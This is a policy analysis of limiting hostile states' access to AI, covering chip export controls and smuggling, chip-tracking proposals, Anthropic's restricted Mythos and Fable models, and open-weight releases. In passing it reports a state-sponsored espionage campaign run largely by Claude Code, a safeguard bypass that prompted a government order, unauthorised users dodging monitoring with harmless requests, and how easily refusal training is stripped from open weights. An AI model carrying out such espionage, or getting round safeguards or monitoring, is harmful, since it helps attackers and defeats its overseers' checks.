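These results come from a model, and the defences performed much worse against some newer drones. They also did nothing to stop the fighters on the ground who often attack at the same time. A poor government can afford to protect an airfield or a mine more easily than hundreds of villages, and it must keep replacing equipment as its enemies adapt.

For Mali or Burkina Faso, defence still looks like a better use of additional money than supply controls, since their enemies buy common goods that export rules are unlikely to stop. Supply controls can do more against the Houthis, whose longest-range weapons need parts that are hard to replace. Defence alone has not been enough against them. Western navies shot down many of the missiles and drones that the Houthis fired at ships, but traffic through the Suez Canal still fell by 70 per cent, according to the UN panel's figures, presumably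 because shipping companies did not want to rely on interceptions to protect their crews.

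## Export controls on AI chips

Advanced AI chips come from even fewer companies than the specialised parts in the Houthis' longest-range weapons. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds.

WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from a company that sells corporate data, puts Nvidia's share of discrete GPUs in 2025 at about 92 per cent. It puts TSMC's share of leading-edge AI chip fabrication at about 90 per cent and China's at about 1 per cent. The Nvidia figure leaves out rival chips that are not GPUs, such as those Google designs for itself, but TSMC makes those too. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps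 in making an AI chip have only one to three manufacturers, while each item of dual-use equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59.

American designs and tools go into nearly all AI chips, so the United States can apply its export law to chips made in Taiwan. It depends more on Dutch and Japanese cooperation to keep chipmaking machines out of China.

### Four years of changing rules

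The US Commerce Department first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. One limit was on how fast data could move between chips, so Nvidia slowed those connections and legally sold the altered chips to China. Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, argues in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that these chips made the rise of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, possible. In October 2023 the department switched to a measure that is harder to design around and required licences for exports to 43 countries to catch resale through third parties, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

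In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the "diffusion rule", which would have rationed chips worldwide. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes its three groups of countries. Close allies would have had almost free access, while China, Russia, Iran and other arms-embargoed states would have had none. Dozens of other countries, including India and Poland, would have faced national caps. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

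Policy on China has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required licences for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but in July it relented. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 per cent, as Evertiq's *Trump approves limited Nvidia H200 AI chip exports to China* (2025) reported. A January 2026 rule capped shipments to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers and required the chips to be tested in the United States. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the US think tank Institute for Progress, estimated that this could permit up to a million chips.

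Beijing then blocked most of the H200s itself. It wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* adds that Beijing worried about hidden vulnerabilities. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). That month Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter.

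### How much leaks

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a 90 per cent range of 20,000 to 800,000. The researchers combined press reports with a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for restricted chips. They acknowledged that the sellers' stock figures were probably unreliable, but concluded that smuggling "significantly undermines" the controls.

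*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how much AI computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate is the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, or about a third of the country's total. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. First, it added up alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up the total to account for undetected cases. Second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. The two results overlap, which gives some reassurance, but the first depends heavily on an assumption that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI based that range partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

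Two unproven cases also make up nearly 90% of the alleged total. In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse people linked to the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as reaching China. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could account for about 86,000. American authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation but have not shown where the rest went. By comparison, a plea deal in the Hao Global case covers just 1,776 chips.

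Customs records offer independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade records often differ, but rarely by that much.

Smuggling may not be the main way China gets around the controls. Heim reports that a Chinese proxy company got TSMC to make about three million chip components for Huawei, China's main AI chip designer. He estimates that their computing power equals that of roughly a million H100s, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling.

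Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, which was generally legal. The Commerce Department used to hold that renting out computing power did not count as an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that by November 2026 such rentals supplied about a fifth of China's computing power and a third of what it could use for frontier training, equal to about 1.2 million H100s.

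A new rule, issued on 16 November 2026, requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives companies from restricted countries the computing power of more than about 750 H100s. It also requires licences for most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. WilmerHale notes that the department had sought a new law to give it this authority, so a court might find that the department lacks it. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose what users see on shopping sites and social media. ChinaTalk fears that a broad reading of this exemption would cover much of the computing power that these companies rent. ChinaTalk also doubts that the department will enforce the rule, because Trump helped to reinstate Jensen Huang, the Nvidia chief executive who had lobbied for sales to China.

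### Four countries, four effects

Export controls have kept more chips from China than from any other country. By Epoch AI's count, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a wider gap, with the United States holding roughly 16 times as much computing power as China. Yet the same article puts China's best models only about six and a half months behind America's.

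Heim explains why such a large gap in chips can produce such a small gap in models. A country with few chips can still concentrate them on one flagship model, which leaves fewer for experiments, training other models and serving customers. So the controls limit how widely China can use AI more than they limit the quality of its best model. This is more useful to China's economic rivals than to a government worried about one dangerous capability.

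Russia has hardly any chip industry of its own. GZERO Media's *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia* cites a Bloomberg analysis of trade data, which found that an Indian pharmaceutical company sold Russian companies more than 1,000 servers containing H100s between April and August 2024. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, which would make at least 8,000 chips. That is close to the bottom of Barnett's range for training a frontier model, though the chips were split among several buyers. Russian customs recorded an 81 per cent fall in imports of ordinary processors from AMD in 2024, and a 95 per cent fall in those from Intel. Local companies dispute those figures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD imports in Russia fell by up to 95%*, and the figures would not include smuggled goods.

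Russia can also make considerable use of AI without large clusters of AI chips. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* reports that Russian developers increasingly rely on Chinese models. Russia's Lancet attack drones use small Nvidia modules to identify and track targets, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia*.

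Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of Iran's AI computing power. It must be small, since all countries other than the United States and China share just 18 per cent of the world's total, and most of that belongs to richer economies. Iran has long bought foreign missile parts through intermediaries, so it can probably obtain some chips. Building a frontier cluster would be much harder, because Iran would need tens of thousands of chips and enough electricity to run them, and it already suffers blackouts.

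Little is known about North Korea's computing power either. A lack of money would not stop it from getting chips, since the FBI blames it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from one exchange in February 2025. But it has little electricity and no chip industry of its own. China is the obvious alternative supplier for both Iran and North Korea, but it is short of AI chips itself. The controls therefore probably restrict those two countries more tightly than China, at least in training AI models.

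### What a leaky control still buys

Suppose a country would own 100,000 AI chips if nobody restricted sales. Under an export control it can make or legally buy only 20,000, and smugglers supply the rest of what it has. Suppose too that its stock of computing power grows at the same rate as new global capacity, which doubles every nine months according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The delay is the time the country needs to reach the stock it would have had without the control:

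Delay = doubling time × log₂ (chips without the control ÷ chips with it)

| Smuggled share of the country's chips | Chips it has | Chips the control removes | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 80,000 | 21 months |
| One-third | 30,000 | 70,000 | 16 months |
| Half | 40,000 | 60,000 | 12 months |

In this example, if smugglers supply a third of the chips, as Epoch AI estimates they do for China, they undo only an eighth of the reduction in chip supply and about a quarter of the delay. The smuggled share can be large because the legal supply is small. CNAS is right that losing five months of delay matters, but 16 months remain.

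The result depends most on how many chips the country would have bought without the control, which nobody can observe. If that number were 40,000 instead of 100,000, a control with one-third smuggling would delay the country by less than four months.

Export controls delay a country's AI capabilities by less than they delay its chips, because algorithms keep improving. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the lowest estimate Barnett reports, and the country learns the new methods as quickly as everyone else, its effective computing power grows 7.5-fold a year. The 16-month delay then shrinks to about seven months. This is close to China's actual lag, but the chip numbers are invented, so the match may be luck. Distillation could shorten the delay further.

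Using its own fuller model, ChinaTalk estimates that the November 2026 rule on rented chips would delay China's frontier computing power by about six months. Each additional tenth of the rented chips that the rule stops lengthens the delay by a little over a month by the end of 2028. About half the uncertainty in the estimate comes from what share of these chips the rule will stop, which depends on licensing decisions and enforcement.

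### Substitutes, lost sales and retaliation

Critics say the controls push China to build its own chip industry, and there is evidence for this. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China after official Nvidia exports paused in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The Chinese government also supports several smaller chip designers, and Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, says Chinese chipmakers could disrupt the global industry over the long term.

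Huawei leads a restricted market, but it has not replaced what China lost. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model.

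Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry before 2022, and its refusal of the H200 suggests that it would protect one even if Washington sold chips freely. The controls probably strengthen China's effort to build that industry, but they also deny it the machines and memory it needs, which seems to matter more for the next few years. The critics may be right about the 2030s, because Washington would have little left to restrict if China had its own supply chain.

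The lost sales are large, but Nvidia can bear them for now. Huang has valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion in the coming years. The bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress replied that other customers would buy those chips, but that depends on demand continuing to exceed supply. Equipment makers are more exposed. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

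Chinese officials call the controls suppression, and China can also restrict exports that the United States needs. It has cut off rare-earth minerals and magnets to the United States, and SemiAnalysis reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said resuming Nvidia sales was necessary to restart those shipments. The Commerce Department had justified the restriction on national security grounds, so linking the sales to rare earths showed Beijing that the controls were negotiable. After the November 2026 rule, China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures.

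Commentators also disagree about whether the controls obstruct agreement on AI safety. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby calls them "an act of aggression" and would consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory, a news site. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, would tighten them during talks so that the United States can bargain from a larger lead. Both men treat the controls as leverage, but this kind of leverage works only if Washington is prepared to give something up. That would be difficult if Congress wrote the restrictions into law.

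### Checking where a chip is

Congress has been moving towards tighter controls. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The bills were not yet law. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one step above the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Match Act would further restrict chipmaking tools. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether exported chips have been diverted.

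The simplest technical way to check a chip's location is to time its response to a message. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a cryptographic signature that only it can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Using several servers can narrow down its location. A slow response proves much less, because network congestion could also cause the delay. A chip that never responds may be in China, but it may also be broken or switched off.

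Chipmakers have said different things in public and in private about whether tracking chips is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist, says Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its chips' location, which makes the industry's objection hard to defend.

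The bill would not necessarily require timed messages, though. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the March version let the department choose other methods, including "periodic" inspections, and gave it up to a year to act. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspections should be random so that owners cannot prepare for them. Location checks would also miss remote use, since a chip in Malaysia reports the same location whoever is renting it.

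Some researchers want chips that can prove what work they have run as well as where they are. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could report on the chip's work to an outside body or block work that breaks agreed rules. Rival states would worry about hidden flaws, so each side could build its own processor and every chip could contain both. If the two processors' outputs disagreed, the chip would lock.

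Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 tampered chips. That is enough to deter someone who needs thousands of chips for a training run. It would do little against a thief who wants to extract a finished model, because one compromised chip might be enough, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. Millions of chips without such processors are already in use, and states would have to register them or wait for them to become obsolete.

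### An agreement with chips as the reward

Export controls don't offer their targets an agreement they can join. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would let a state import advanced chips only if an international agency certified that it regulated frontier AI properly. Members would register their chips and accept audits. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a similar incentive by restricting chemical sales to non-members, but it is harder for an AI developer to do without Nvidia than for a factory to do without one chemical supplier.

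The incentive would be strongest for middle-sized countries that want data centres and cannot make chips. Such an agreement would replace the diffusion rule's fixed groups of countries with conditions that a government could choose to meet. Iran and North Korea would probably stay outside and get no chips, as is mostly the case now, but members would share a duty to stop resale to them.

China is the main difficulty, whether or not it joins the agreement. If it stayed outside, it could eventually sell its own chips to other outsiders, although Huawei has few to spare at present. If it joined, the United States would have to sell China the chips it has withheld for four years, and trust the agency to monitor how Chinese companies used them. Belfield also assumes that AI progress will continue to depend on ever more computing power. He accepts that his case would weaken if better algorithms,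 or training spread across many small sites, allowed developers to manage with less.

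## Restricted access to Claude Mythos in 2026

Chip controls can stop a hostile government from training a frontier model, but it may still be able to use an American one over the internet. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that spies had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while human operators made the main decisions. The group broke into only a few of its targets, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

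Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days tracing it, closing accounts as it found them and warning the targets. Most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic, and some security researchers complained that it published no technical details they could check. If Anthropic's description is accurate, a hosted model gave a state substantial help with spying, but the company could watch the spies and cut them off. Closing the accounts did not recover anything they had already stolen.

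### A model for selected defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Over a few weeks, the company had used it to find thousands of software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It also describes a flaw in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

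An attacker who finds such a flaw can exploit it until the developer writes a fix, called a patch, and users install it. If defenders find the flaw first, they can fix it before anyone attacks. Anthropic therefore gave access to Mythos to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The programme, named Project Glasswing, offered up to $100 million worth of free use.

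Anthropic did not expect the head start to last long. In June, it predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Fortune (2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic had also privately warned senior American officials about large-scale cyberattacks. But a company also gets publicity from saying its product is too dangerous to sell, so independent tests of Mythos were important.

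### What British testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute first tested Mythos on exercises in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

A real attack requires many such steps in sequence. The institute had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where taking full control requires 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in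 new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that in May a newer version completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

These networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers had given it network access. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

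That is still a good reason to limit access. State hackers can already break into weakly defended systems, so a criminal gang without their skills would probably gain more from the model. Any such limit has to work quickly, though. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time of cyber capabilities fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

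### Unauthorised users

Later in April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor and said it had found no breach of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that a contractor's employee had let colleagues in. The group reportedly used the model only for simple tasks, such as making websites, so that Anthropic would not notice.

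Nobody reported any harm from this, and Anthropic could still shut the users out because they had access to the model but not its weights. But the restriction had failed within weeks of the launch, against people who do not seem to have been professional spies. They reportedly avoided notice by making harmless requests, which shows a limit of monitoring that looks only for harmful ones.

In October, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described another intrusion, this time through third-party software. An outside supplier was again the weak point, although getting into business systems is not the same as stealing a model. Each organisation that joins a programme like Glasswing brings its own staff and suppliers. Anthropic announced on 2 June that it would admit about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, and said each would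 have to meet its security requirements first.

### Fable 5 and the order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but has safeguards that block cybersecurity work. Before the release, Anthropic's staff, private companies and the American and British governments spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these safeguards. None found a "universal jailbreak", meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of the blocked abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that somebody would probably find one eventually. The company relied on monitoring to catch what the safeguards missed, and kept customers' data for 30 days to support this.

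Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients that AI developers and their customers should consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality.

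*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government acted after Amazon, a Glasswing partner, said it had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026), Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

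On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The company had agreed to look harder for security risks, work with the government on security for these and future models, and report malicious use. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement. Fortune called the result a "fragile truce" in its headline for Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

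### Is remote access an export?

The Commerce Department relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows it to impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. A separate regulation allows the department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

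Lawyers doubted that either power covered hosted access, in which the weights never leave the company. In an analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown notes that the department said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user does not receive the code or underlying technology. As with the later rule on rented chips, a bill then before Congress to give the department authority over remote access suggests that it lacked that authority.

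Mayer Brown also points out that the regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, whereas Lutnick's order covered every foreigner. The department had not previously treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

The legal case for the order looks weak, but the worry behind it is reasonable. Export law developed to control the transfer of goods, files and technical knowledge. The 2025 espionage campaign suggests that a foreign intelligence service can get much of a model's value without receiving any of these. A clear law on remote access would be better than stretching the old rules, and it could cover particular users or countries instead of all foreigners.

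### Whether the order was worth it

Anthropic objected that the bypass had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that if the government recalled every model with such a weakness, companies would have to stop releasing new models. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

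More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, supported Anthropic in an open letter and asked the government to lift the restrictions. They know the subject well, though some work for companies that had an interest in getting the models back, such as Nvidia, a Glasswing partner.

The government never publicly explained how serious the bypass was, so outsiders cannot settle the argument. It may have known of dangers that Anthropic did not. But the two were already in dispute, because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. According to a person close to Anthropic, officials had also tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

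The order kept foreign intelligence services from using the two models for 18 days. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, however, those services could have found the same flaws with other models during that time. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders for two weeks and did nothing to protect the weights from theft.

The negotiations produced the more lasting benefit. A person familiar with the matter said Anthropic added another safeguard against bypasses. Researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", according to 9to5Google. The safeguards also make Fable 5 more likely to pass a request to a less capable model, which inconveniences people with legitimate work. The government could probably have obtained these changes without a worldwide shutdown, since Anthropic was already cooperating with government testers.

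Anthropic's own decision in April looks like the better measure. It kept Mythos-level hacking ability away from ordinary customers, including criminals who could have bought access, while defenders used the model.

### What defenders did with the head start

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic did not report how many flaws its partners had fixed in total.

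Better figures exist for open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported to them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November. The figures include flaws that other Claude models found.

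| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers were fixing a larger share of the reported flaws by November, but the number waiting for a patch had roughly tripled, and patches protect only the users who install them. Some of the reports may be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an independent check. Outside security firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only 6,376 of almost 38,000.

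Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, is more critical. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch and found 202 fixes, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. The headline number of serious flaws is therefore probably too high, although Garrity agrees that AI tools are very useful for finding flaws.

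He also found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. These are few, but they show that keeping a flaw secret does not stop others from discovering it. A flaw that goes unpatched for months is dangerous if an attacker gets a model as good as Mythos in that time.

Most of the delay comes from the time people need to check and repair the code. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Businesses repairing their own software moved much faster, using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, but the comparison suggests that a head start helps much more when defenders have staff ready to use it. Anthropic seems to have accepted this, since it began shifting its support towards repairs in June and later offered $35 million in credits to groups securing open-source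 software.

Partners worried that attackers would target them if details of their findings leaked, so their agreements with Anthropic included confidentiality protections. In a news report, Babu writes that Anthropic later adapted these protections so that partners could tell other companies, regulators and open-source maintainers what they had found. Babu also reports that the Pentagon is using Mythos to find and patch flaws across the US government, even as it tries to stop using Anthropic's products.

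### The rules for the strongest cyber models now

Anthropic now offers several levels of access. The public can use Fable 5 with its safeguards. Since August, some business customers have also been able to have Mythos 5 scan their own code. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model other instructions. This seems a good compromise, because a patch is far less useful to an attacker than a model that will write an attack on request. Some risk remains, since a list of flaws in widely used code would also help an attacker.

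Security professionals who want to work with the models directly can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. On 6 October the company divided the programme into three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1, and said Glasswing members would move to the Specialized Access tier. The programme could grow very large, because Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will need the strongest tools. Checking that many applicants as carefully as the first 50 partners would be very hard.

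OpenAI has taken a similar approach. In June, at the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, though it said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". In September it judged GPT-6 Astra to be its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level on its scale of cyber risk. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it planned to expand access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

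Most of these rules are company policy. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers show advanced models to the government before release but does not require them to. Mythos also helped prompt talks on AI between the United States and China, but no agreement yet requires developers in either country to restrict models with similar abilities.

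## Copied and openly released models

Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 for every user in June 2026 because its customers had never had the weights. Nobody can do that to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a month later. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since published K3's weights. The licence requires some businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, but criminals can ignore that requirement.

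### Why nobody can recall a published model

Anyone who downloads a weights file can copy it, so deleting the original doesn't remove the other copies. In 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for it, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating.

A developer that publishes a model's weights also can no longer monitor its use, close users' accounts or repair its safeguards. The model may still refuse some requests because its developer trained it to, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute.

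In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Chip controls, for instance, can delay only the next model.

### How a capability leaves its first developer

Another company can develop the same capability on its own. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) attributes the Chinese company Z.ai's strength mainly to skill and long experience. Z.ai's first GLM model came out in March 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Blocking Chinese users from American models would not stop this kind of progress, though a chip shortage can slow it.

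Distillation makes a model easier to copy, but it passes on only what shows in the original model's answers, so the copier can't easily reproduce an ability that the original company keeps out of its public service.

A thief who takes a model's weights gets the whole model at once, without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) describes 38 ways an attacker might do this and concludes that companies could not yet protect their weights from the most capable states. No company or government seems to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model, but this is only slightly reassuring, because neither the thief nor the victim would want to announce it.

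The publication of weights probably matters much more than theft for armed groups' access to AI models. A state that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret from armed groups as well as rivals, while a developer that publishes a model's weights makes them available to everyone.

### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open model and counted back to the most recent date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. It then averaged these gaps.

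"Not clearly better" is a lenient test. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and the open model had to come out ahead only 5 per cent of the time. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

AISI tested only hacking ability. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks that tested particular skills. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that AISI also used to test Claude Mythos, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such exercises.

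Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its research, has more recent figures.

| Source | Ability | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI | Hacking | Open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
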